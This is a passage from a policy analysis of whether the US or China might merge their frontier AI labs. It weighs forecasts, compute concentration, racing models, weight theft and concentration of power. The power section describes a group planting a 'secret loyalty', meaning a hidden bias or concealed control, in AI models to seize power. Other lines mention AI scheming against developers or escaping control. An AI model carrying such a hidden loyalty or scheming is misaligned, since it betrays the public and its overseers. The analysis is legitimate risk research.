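Under the third rule, a leader could never get much more than ten times ahead. But a government would have to impose these rules before the leader became powerful enough to refuse them, and the US government had adopted none of them by December 2026. Evidence of a runaway leader is weak so far. Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and Chinese models stayed close behind both. Automated research could change this quickly, so the second argument is harder to dismiss than the one about costs.

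The argument from national security is that a government will not leave such an important technology to private companies. Forethought expects heavy government involvement but points out that defence contracts and partnerships can provide it without a merger. Events in 2026 support this view, as the US government gained early access to new models and temporarily forced two offline while the labs stayed separate.

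### What stands in the way

Price is the most obvious obstacle to merging the labs by buying them. Anthropic reportedly sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it sold shares. At $2 trillion, buying Anthropic alone would cost roughly as much as a year of federal discretionary spending. The new owner would also have to take on Anthropic's spending commitments or pay its suppliers for breaking them. Exchanging shares would require no cash, but the owners of five very different businesses would have to agree on what each lab was worth.

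The labs' founders are unlikely to make a merger easy. Former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, helped found OpenAI before falling out with it. One source of hope is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and to assist it instead. Nobody has tested that promise, and the companies could disagree about which project deserved the help.

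Researchers can quit even if their employers agree to merge. Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary merger, and a forced one would face lawsuits over the government's authority and the compensation. Courts can take a long time to rule, but a judge who suspended the order for even a few months in the meantime might ruin a project meant for an emergency.

Many voters want the state to do more about AI, but they disagree about what it should do. Ackerman wants public ownership, while the R Street Institute sees such calls as a recurring response to powerful new technologies. On the right, Kyrylenko (2026) objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that even partial government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. A president who wanted to merge the labs would struggle to build a majority from people who distrust both the companies and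 the government.

### Events that could clear the way

A major AI accident or attack would change public opinion more than anything else. If a model helped kill thousands of people, Congress might pass a law within days that it would otherwise never consider. But the natural response would be to stop the lab responsible, and the export order of June 2026 took two models offline within hours. Officials would merge the labs only if they also thought that separate companies could not develop AI safely.

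The theft of a frontier model would strengthen the case for a single secure site, especially if thieves had stolen from several labs. But the government could instead require strong security at every lab and help pay for it, which would be quicker than moving everyone. A theft would also give the thief a model close to the frontier, so officials might fear the disruption of a merger more than another theft.

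A war over Taiwan would give the government its best case for a forced merger. It would stop most production of advanced chips, leaving the labs to share those already in American data centres. The president could easily argue that chips were "scarce and critical" under the Defense Production Act and direct them to one project. Truman's failed steel seizure showed that war doesn't remove every legal limit, but directing chips doesn't require taking over a company.

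A financial collapse would weaken the shareholders, who are the main obstacle to a merger in peacetime. Owners who would refuse a merger at $1 trillion might accept one to avoid bankruptcy, as the owners of failing companies often do. The government would also have a reason to step in, because a lab that broke its contracts could bring down the companies building its data centres.

OpenAI came close to asking for public support in November 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that it would welcome a federal backstop for its investments in chips and data centres. Under a backstop, the government promises to cover some of the losses. Friar and Sam Altman then backed away from the idea. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, counted 522 traders betting on whether OpenAI would get such a backstop by the end of June 2026.

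A rescue need not produce a single lab. The government could lend to a failing company, as Britain did with ICL, or let a healthy one buy it. If OpenAI failed and Microsoft took over its research, the number of leading labs might not change.

### What forecasters expect

The most careful forecast is in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which describes a 2025 workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would be the first to develop a system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone develops one in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

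The average answer was 34 per cent, which the group divided among five kinds of project:

- A consortium of two or more labs: 14 per cent.
- A single company working under contract: 9 per cent.
- A government laboratory: 4 per cent.
- A company that the government nationalizes partway through: 4 per cent.
- A company that the government legally compels to do the work: 3 per cent.

Only the consortium necessarily involves several labs, and even that could leave out most of the leading ones. Four participants favoured it because the government would not want to pick a winner, but two doubted that rival companies could work together. Five thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Four thought such AI might arrive before a slow-moving government could build it.

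The organisers also showed the group 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs, and none of the 35 involved nationalization. Weighting all five categories equally would give 59 per cent, far above the group's answer, so the forecast depends heavily on whether AI is more like the very expensive projects or the earlier AI breakthroughs. Participants barely changed their minds during the three hours, and their average uncertainty range was 11 to 61 per cent.

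Other forecasts come from public prediction websites. Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting, hosts *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* and *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024). PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* and Octagon AI give prices for a similar question on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* covers a market on public ownership.

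| Question | Date of forecast | Probability | Participation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Washington "take control of any US AI company or project" by the end of 2028? | Late 2025 | 20% | 82 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Will it take "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030? | March 2026 | 37% | Kalshi traders | PredictMarketCap |
| The same Kalshi question | June 2026 | 40% | 419 contracts traded | Octagon AI |
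| Will the group that develops the first AGI be "part of a nationalized organization"? | End of 2024 | 12% | 69 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Will any frontier AI company undergo "soft nationalization" before 2030? | Opened December 2024 | 75% | 3 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Will the US government hold shares in OpenAI by the end of 2026? | June 2026 | 64% | Market traders | Prediction Hunt |

None of these questions is about a merger. The first three forecasts would come true if the government took control of one small start-up and left every leading lab alone. The Metaculus estimate for control before 2029 had risen only to 23 per cent by about June 2026, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

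The Kalshi price deserves little weight. The 419 contracts pay one dollar each, so they could pay out at most $419, and in April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later. Three people's opinion about soft nationalization deserves even less weight, particularly because the term can include ordinary government contracts. In an online discussion of the 2024 commission report, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, one commenter thought large government contracts would already look like soft nationalization.

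Traders can easily overreact to politicians. The market on OpenAI's shares jumped from 14 to 64 per cent within days of Trump's remarks in June, though no law or agreement had changed. No government stake in OpenAI had become public by early December.

### Rough odds for three outcomes

The following estimates are judgements based on the cases and forecasts, not the output of a model. They cover the period to the end of 2030, and the outcomes can overlap.

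| Outcome by the end of 2030 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The national government owns part of a leading lab | About 40% | Already true |
| The government forces two or more leading labs under one command, by order or threat | About 5% | About 10% |
| A leading lab runs out of money and the government arranges for another to absorb it | About 10% | About 20% |

Partial ownership is the most likely of the three in the United States because people who agree on little else support it. Lichtenberg and Moon report that Trump and Altman have both suggested versions of it. A small stake would also leave the founders in charge. The estimate is still below even odds because the companies would have to give up shares or Congress would have to pay for them, and neither had happened six months after Trump raised the idea.

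A forced merger is less likely than the 14 per cent the workshop gave for a consortium, because that figure also covered voluntary projects and a period five years longer. The government has also found that it can control releases without merging labs. A war over Taiwan would make a merger much more likely, perhaps one chance in four. The estimate for China is higher because Beijing has merged national champions before and Chinese labs would have less protection in court. However, Beijing's recent investments in several labs suggest that it isn't planning a merger.

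OpenAI and Anthropic are the main American candidates for a merger caused by market failure, since the other three leading labs belong to companies with large businesses outside AI. A downturn could leave either short of money, though a private buyer might appear before the government had to find one. China has more labs with heavy losses, and city governments that have invested in them might prefer a merger to a bankruptcy. In either country, several labs would have to fail before only one remained. The chance of a single national project by 2030, by any route, is probably no more than 3 per cent in the United States and 5 per cent in China.

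## Whether a merger would reduce the number of AI powers

If the United States merged its AI labs, the world would have far fewer independent developers of frontier AI. The effect on the number of AI powers depends on whether one counts labs or governments, and on how China, US allies and the labs' staff respond.

### Weighting labs by size

A plain count of labs treats a company with a quarter of the world's frontier compute the same as one with a fiftieth. Political scientists had this problem with parliaments. In 1979 Laakso and Taagepera proposed the "effective number" of parties, which gives large parties more weight than small ones. Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, uses it to compare party systems across Europe. For AI labs, the formula is:

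N = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

Each share is one lab's fraction of the world's frontier compute. N equals the number of labs if their shares are equal, and is lower if they are not.

*Effective number of political parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the formula from a weighted average over voters, and the same reasoning works for chips. A lab with 25 per cent of the chips has a 25 per cent chance of owning a chip picked at random, so the owner's share of all chips is, on average, the sum of the labs' squared shares. If that average is one fifth, compute is as concentrated as it would be with five equal labs, and N is 5.

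Suppose that four American labs have 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of frontier compute, three Chinese labs have 10, 8 and 7, and one lab elsewhere has the remaining 5. These shares are invented. The squares of the shares add up to about 0.159, so N is 6.3.

| Invented situation | N, counting labs | N, counting countries |
|---|---|---|
| No mergers | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Only the Chinese labs merge | 5.0 | 1.8 |
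| Only the American labs merge | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Both countries merge their labs | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Both merge, and 10 points move from the American project to an allied lab | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Most of the fall comes from the American merger, because the American labs are the largest. The number of small labs has little effect on N. Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, but even if 25 of them had 1 per cent of compute each, N before any merger would rise only from 6.3 to 7.1. The index therefore doesn't capture Gul's main point, that a country with many capable labs can withstand the loss of a few.

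*The Effective Number of Parties* (2009), an article in the journal Party Politics, finds that the index tends to be too high when the largest party has more than half the total, as the merged American project would. The article's alternative index would give about 1.5 after the American merger instead of 1.9.

Neither index measures whether a lab can build a frontier model. A party with 70 per cent of the seats can outvote everyone else, but a lab with 70 per cent of the chips can't stop a smaller lab from training a model. A lab with 7 per cent of the chips might be a pole if that is enough compute to reach the frontier.

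### Who makes the decision

Each lab counts as a separate AI power for decisions it makes independently, but a country's labs count as one power when their government decides for them. In 2026, US labs made some decisions independently and the government made others for them.

The government already had a strong say over who could use a finished model, so merging the American labs would change little about those decisions.

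The labs still decided what to train next and how quickly. No official could order Google to drop a line of research because Anthropic was already pursuing it. A merger would put one authority in charge of those decisions, so the fall from 6.3 to 1.9 better indicates the effect on research.

Chinese officials likewise stopped the sale of Manus and restricted researchers' travel, but Liang Wenfeng kept control of DeepSeek's research. In a war, both governments would probably take over many more decisions, leaving two main poles whether or not the labs had merged. A merger can therefore remove fewer poles when a government already controls its labs tightly.

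### Rivals that a merger could create

A Chinese merger in response to an American one would reduce N slightly, from 1.9 to 1.8, but it could increase the number of countries able to compete. In the example, the American project's largest rival would grow from 10 to 25 per cent of the world's compute. If a frontier training run needed 15 per cent, no Chinese lab would have enough compute for one before the Chinese merger, and the American project would be the only pole. The merged Chinese project would have enough, which would make it a second pole.

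Staff who refused to join the American project might found labs abroad, and allied governments might pay for labs of their own. In the table, this raises N from 1.8 to 2.3. Departing researchers could take their knowledge but not their chips, so ten points of compute would have to come from new investment. The allied lab would be a separate pole only if it could ignore Washington's wishes. If the American government could stop the lab's chip supply, it would be more accurate to count the lab as American, and N would return to 1.8.

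The merged project might have factions. Teams from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep their own managers and methods and compete for chips. They could delay a decision, leak it to the press or resign together, which would make the project harder for one person to control. But a faction would become a separate AI power only if it gained control of some of the data centres, because until then it would need the director's permission to train a model.

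### How far behind Chinese models are

There are two poles only if Chinese labs are close enough to the frontier to matter. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, found that American labs built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The American lead over China has shrunk unevenly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, estimates values from Epoch's chart. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to nine by November. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

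CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

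DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. On one public mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate is probably nearer the truth. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers can't train for tests they haven't seen.

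The same problem affects more optimistic accounts of Chinese progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", but warned that benchmarks were becoming less reliable. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent, a record low. If the tests are too easy, a 3 per cent difference in scores could still mean a lag of several months.

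Kimi K3 is a good example. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a web page and app design test. A week after its release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found it well behind American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target software, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

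Chinese labs were therefore probably several months behind in 2026, and further behind in some skills than others. The lag may grow to as much as nine months because of chip controls and American efforts to stop Chinese labs from learning from American models (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

### Open weights

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. A government or company that neither superpower trusts can therefore use AI nearly as capable as the best models of a few months earlier.

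This spreads the use of AI much more widely than compute shares suggest, but it creates few new AI powers, because most users still depend on someone else for the next generation of models. American developers benefit too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American companies that have built products on Chinese open models.

An American merger would not end the supply of open models, because many of the best ones are Chinese. A Chinese merger might end it, since a single lab would have no domestic rival to stop it from closing its models. Existing copies would remain but would fall further behind newer models each month.

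### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, developers send difficult questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keep its useful answers, and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They needed one query for each answer, which they could then use many times.

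A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic's figures don't settle the dispute. The company alleged that four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP reports that these are Anthropic's allegations and cover different periods for different firms. Alibaba accounted for at least 28.8 million exchanges, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. If distilling Claude were the main source of Chinese progress, one might expect Alibaba and MiniMax to be well ahead of Moonshot and DeepSeek, and they are not. But a few well-chosen answers can be more useful than many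 ordinary ones, Anthropic may have missed some accounts, and the firms could also have distilled other companies' models.

Better evidence comes from American efforts to restrict distillation and chip access, which have apparently slowed Chinese labs without stopping them. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had improved their safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that compute entirely. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, and says a new design lets it match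 models three or four times its size.

For this reason tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A Chinese lab that relied heavily on American models would also slow down, while one that relied on its own research could catch up.

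If a merged American project kept its best models secret, China would have only the AI capabilities it developed itself and whatever it could steal. It might then become a weaker second AI power, even if the American project progressed no faster than today's labs.

### From two poles to one

A merger could also make the American project faster. In the invented example, the largest American lab has 25 per cent of the world's compute before the merger and 70 per cent afterwards, or 2.8 times as much. Research might speed up by less than that, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If its speed rose with the square root of compute, it would go about 1.7 times as fast. A lead of seven months would then grow to about 15 months after a year, measured at the original pace. China would still be a pole despite that large American lead.

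Automated AI research could make such a lead more lasting. Suppose each doubling of a country's AI capability takes half as long as the one before. China is at level 1 and needs a year to reach level 2, where the United States already is. The United States then reaches level 4 after six months, level 8 after nine and level 16 after ten and a half, while China is still below level 2. The American lead remains one year, but the gap in capability keeps growing.

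Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole economies. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. If growth keeps accelerating after AGI, the leader can pull away, without attacking anyone, until it produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output. It would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. Forethought calls the argument speculative, and concludes that the leader would outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to.

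For an American merger to leave one pole by this route, several things would have to be true:

- The labs would have to combine their chips and teams quickly. ICL took six years to replace its two predecessors' incompatible computers, and even a one-year delay could use up the whole American lead.
- AI would have to keep speeding up research faster than the remaining problems became harder. If progress ran into a limit, China would reach the same limit a few months or years later.
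- The American project would have to keep its weights and methods secret. A stolen model could give China most of the benefit of the project's latest research.
- China would have to lack the compute to catch up, even after merging its own labs and making more of its own chips.
- Other countries would have to let it happen. Forethought sets aside whether they would use military force to stop the leader.

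A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small country could outgrow all the others if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The commenter expects secrecy to become easier once AI systems do the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak or spy. That would help only late in the process, because at the start of a merger hundreds of people would know the most important methods, and some of them would be deciding whether to leave.

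China's nuclear weapons make the last condition especially doubtful. If China saw the United States pulling ahead, it would have reason to act while its weapons could still deter an attack. It could, for example, sabotage American data centres or cut off supplies. The United States would also need to use its better models to build factories, power stations and weapons before it could control other countries, which would give China more time to respond.

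## Effects on racing, security and concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar's 2024 note for Forethought is still the fullest analysis of how a merger would change labs' behaviour. They compare several American projects with a single one, which the government might create by merging the labs or by closing all but the leader. They count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the United States.

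### Racing between American labs

Companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A single American project would not face that pressure from domestic rivals, though its teams might still compete with one another.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, partly because the government could regulate the race between separate labs. Competition can also improve safety. Competing labs have reason to look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer models if customers want and can recognise them.

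Aaron Scher, who made the strongest case for merging in the online discussion of the note, replied that he had seen no such race to the top in the previous year. He said that most of the safety research he saw had no direct use in products, and that a lab that shared a real solution would be giving valuable secrets to its competitors. He got some support from a later exchange about how companies had released models that blatantly lied, which many customers used anyway because they were more capable.

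Scher's main argument is that each additional lab adds another chance of building a dangerous AI. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If each draw carries a 5 per cent risk, five labs that each draw once run a combined risk of about 23 per cent. Hadshar answered that more labs also mean more attempts at making AI safe. Davidson added that one responsible lab might prove that ordinary training produces AI that schemes against its developers, which would make every other lab more careful.

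Scher and Davidson disagree about whether one safe AI could protect people from a dangerous one. Scher thinks attack is easier than defence, so a single dangerous AI could be fatal. Davidson thinks that, for now, one good lab does more good than one bad lab does harm, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. The urn analogy also makes merging look safer than it is, because a single project would still train one model after another, and would train fewer only if it were more willing to stop.

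A single project might be easier to pause than several competing labs, because fewer people would have to agree. Researchers who saw early signs of scheming could also investigate without a domestic rival passing them. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would be easier to stop than many, though the government could pause several labs if it supervised them closely enough.

### How a race lowers safety

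Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple mathematical model of a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. It has three main quantities:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Safety effort, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
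- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI has probability *s* of working and 1 − *s* of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader needs to cut safety only until the runner-up has no reason to compete. If the gap between them is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the runner-up gains nothing by competing. In general, the winner's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum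 of 1. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, which makes the winner less safe.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also costs the team ε/*n*, because it would have won one time in *n* anyway and now wins with a riskier AI. The gain and the cost balance when:

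s = µ / (e × n)

Safety again cannot exceed 1. With more teams, each has less to lose from taking risks, so safety falls.

The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The table applies the model's formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

| What teams know | Skill matters little (µ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (µ = 5): two teams | Five teams |
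|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The percentages are the risk of disaster. Five teams are safer than two in only one of the six comparisons, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability. Later research summarised in *Information Hazards in AI Races* complicates this finding, because a team that overestimates its rival may take more risks, and a team that learns it is far behind may give up.

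The model fits a national merger imperfectly because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity, while American labs probably mind losing to one another less than losing to China. With five American labs and one Chinese project, µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and no information about capabilities, the risk is 67 per cent. If the American labs merge, leaving two teams, the risk falls to zero. But if the merger also raises enmity between the two countries to 1, the risk falls only to 50 per cent.

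In the model, merging doesn't pool anyone's compute, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Participants in *AI arms race*, an online discussion, suggested adding a government regulator and allowing for safety measures that make a product work better. The model also ends when somebody builds a successful AI, so it doesn't cover what the winner would do with the power.

### A speed limit instead of a merger

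In recent economic models, too, more competitors usually means more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. It also finds that consolidation can help in some circumstances, as can regulation.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with a common limit on research. The model covers the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. A month's delay lowers the danger by giving safety research more time, but a racing lab accepts the delay only if the danger falls by at least:

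N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* (0.25 per cent a month) is the rate at which they discount later profits. κ (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π (0.5) is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. For three labs, the total is about 8.3 per cent. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept the delay for only 0.25 per cent, because none would fall behind the others.

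Gan's model puts the risk of catastrophe at 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Under the common rule, the risk is 6 per cent. With only one lab, the formula gives 0.25 per cent, so in this model regulation could reduce risk as much as a merger. The rule must bind every lab, because if one of three labs slowed down alone, the risk would fall only to 57 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, since it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

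These percentages are illustrative. Gan fitted the model to the 75 per cent starting risk, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. Reaching 6 per cent in the main case also takes 69 months instead of 18, and the model includes no foreign competitor. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47 per cent. Chinese labs are several months behind, so American labs could probably not wait much longer than 12 months, whether merged or following a common rule.

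### Racing with China

By pooling American compute, a merger could help the United States move faster and build a longer lead. That lead could give the American project time to stop for safety work at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a merger would increase the US lead. China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project might also become bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. Xavier O'Rourke, who commented on the Forethought note, argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, and fixing failed training runs, and that a single project would probably make these decisions worse than the best of several competing companies. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow the United States down,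 but said a very large gain in compute could change her mind.

Another commenter thought a slowdown was the best reason to merge, because it would give researchers more time to make AI safe. One of the note's writers replied that bureaucracy slows useful work along with dangerous work. The extra time would also do little good if China used it to catch up.

A longer lead helps only if the project's leaders are willing to use it to slow down. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. The fear of falling behind that would persuade Congress to create the project would also push its leaders to hurry, which weakens the case for merging as a form of caution.

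Two rivals can sometimes hold back without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two equally advanced firms that both pause while their AI is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once it is well beyond that. An American and a Chinese project might also both pause if they acted early. Gan notes that such restraint is harder to sustain when competitors can hide their capabilities, so a secret American project could make a joint pause less likely.

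### Protecting the weights

A single project could spend more on its defences than any separate lab, and it would give thieves only one target. Scher illustrates the second advantage with invented numbers, in which a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three labs, the thief would have to divide its effort and might have only a 33 per cent chance at each, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 70 per cent.

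The three labs would be as secure as the single project only if the thief's chance of success at each were about 21 per cent, or about 13 per cent if there were five labs. These figures assume that the break-ins are independent and that every lab's model is equally worth stealing. Merging would have less benefit if the labs shared suppliers and defences, because they would tend to be breached together, or if the thief could get only an older or weaker model from the least secure lab.

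Davidson and Hadshar argue that by merging its labs into a single project, the US government would show China how much it valued AGI, and that China might then try harder to steal the weights. In Scher's example, the merger would stop helping if this extra effort raised China's chance of success against the single project from 50 to 70 per cent.

One critic said that security should be compared between projects with equally capable models. The critic argued that a merged project might attract more attacks simply because it reached dangerous capabilities sooner, and that its security could still be better at each level of capability. Hadshar replied that even at the same level, China would probably put more effort into attacking a merged project, because the merger would signal that the United States wanted to dominate.

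Fewer labs might also mean fewer people able to leak secrets, but this depends on how much the project grows. Hadshar gives the example of three labs with 100 employees each merging into a government project with 1,000. The project would have one security system instead of three, but more than three times as many people who could make a mistake or spy for China.

The most important question is whether the government could protect several labs well enough. Hadshar expected that it could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps to the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Harris and Harris are much more pessimistic because they believe China has already penetrated every frontier lab. If they are right, the case for one secure site is stronger, but moving people and weights there from compromised labs could also bring in spies.

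Better security would probably do more against criminals and terrorists than against China. Each improvement leaves fewer small groups able to steal models, while China has the skill and motive to keep trying. Keeping models from small groups is still a substantial benefit if stolen models could help people make weapons.

### Concentrated power

A merged project would have more chips and researchers than any single lab has now, and no American competitor to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

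Customers could lose power too. Competing labs have to sell good models cheaply or lose business, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. One commenter expected the project to sell them anyway, because a monopolist can charge far more than its costs. A reply in the note's defense was that the project could sell weaker models at a high price and use the strongest to extend its lead.

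Davidson and Hadshar are most concerned about a coup. A small group that wanted to seize power with AI would need models that nobody else could match and that obeyed the group rather than the law. A single project makes it easier to get such a lead. To secure the models' obedience, the group might give them a "secret loyalty", meaning a hidden bias towards its interests or a concealed way to take control of them. Such a loyalty would be harder to discover because fewer outside experts could examine comparable systems. The group could then keep power for a very long time, because AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal might otherwise bring it down.

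Racing creates a similar danger in separate labs, because a chief executive facing fierce competition can more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. Several labs might also conspire. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having more than one project would ease much of the concern, but that three projects could collude and would still hold a great deal of power.

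Government control isn't necessarily safer than private control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a state project to end up ruling the world, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. Nobody in the country could do the same to a project the government ran. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that placing so much power in one organisation would encourage ruthless people to fight for control of it.

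These arguments assume that people will control advanced AI. If AI escaped human control, the number of labs would matter mainly because of its effect on safety. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than the estimates of many others who study the problem. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher has reason to give more weight to racing and less to coups, but might still oppose merging the labs if it would intensify the race with China.

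### What would change the verdict

Davidson and Hadshar would reconsider their tentative verdict against merging, which rests mainly on the concentration of power, if:

- the government could protect one project well enough but not several
- regulation could not control the race between American labs
- a merger would speed up the United States much more than China
- someone designed limits that a powerful project could not evade
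- AI takeover or the spread of dangerous weapons turned out to be a much greater risk than dictatorship
- the realistic choice were between a well-run single project and badly regulated labs
- a single project proved inevitable.

Events since 2024 have made the second condition look more likely. The US government has influenced releases, but the Accord sets no limit on how fast labs train new models. The sixth condition is harder to judge, because a government competent enough to run one project well could probably regulate several well too. One commenter opposed a merger under President Trump because they expected him to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers.

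A later reply in the discussion, apparently by Davidson, expressed more concern about racing than the original note. It said that two projects were probably better than either one or six. On that view, merging some of the five leading American labs could help, as long as at least two independent ones remained.

### Between one project and many

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a central body that would only train general-purpose base models and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would adapt the models into products, test them for particular uses and compete to sell them. No American lab would race to train a larger base model, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. Bans on advertising, lobbying and owning media companies could keep the central body out of politics.

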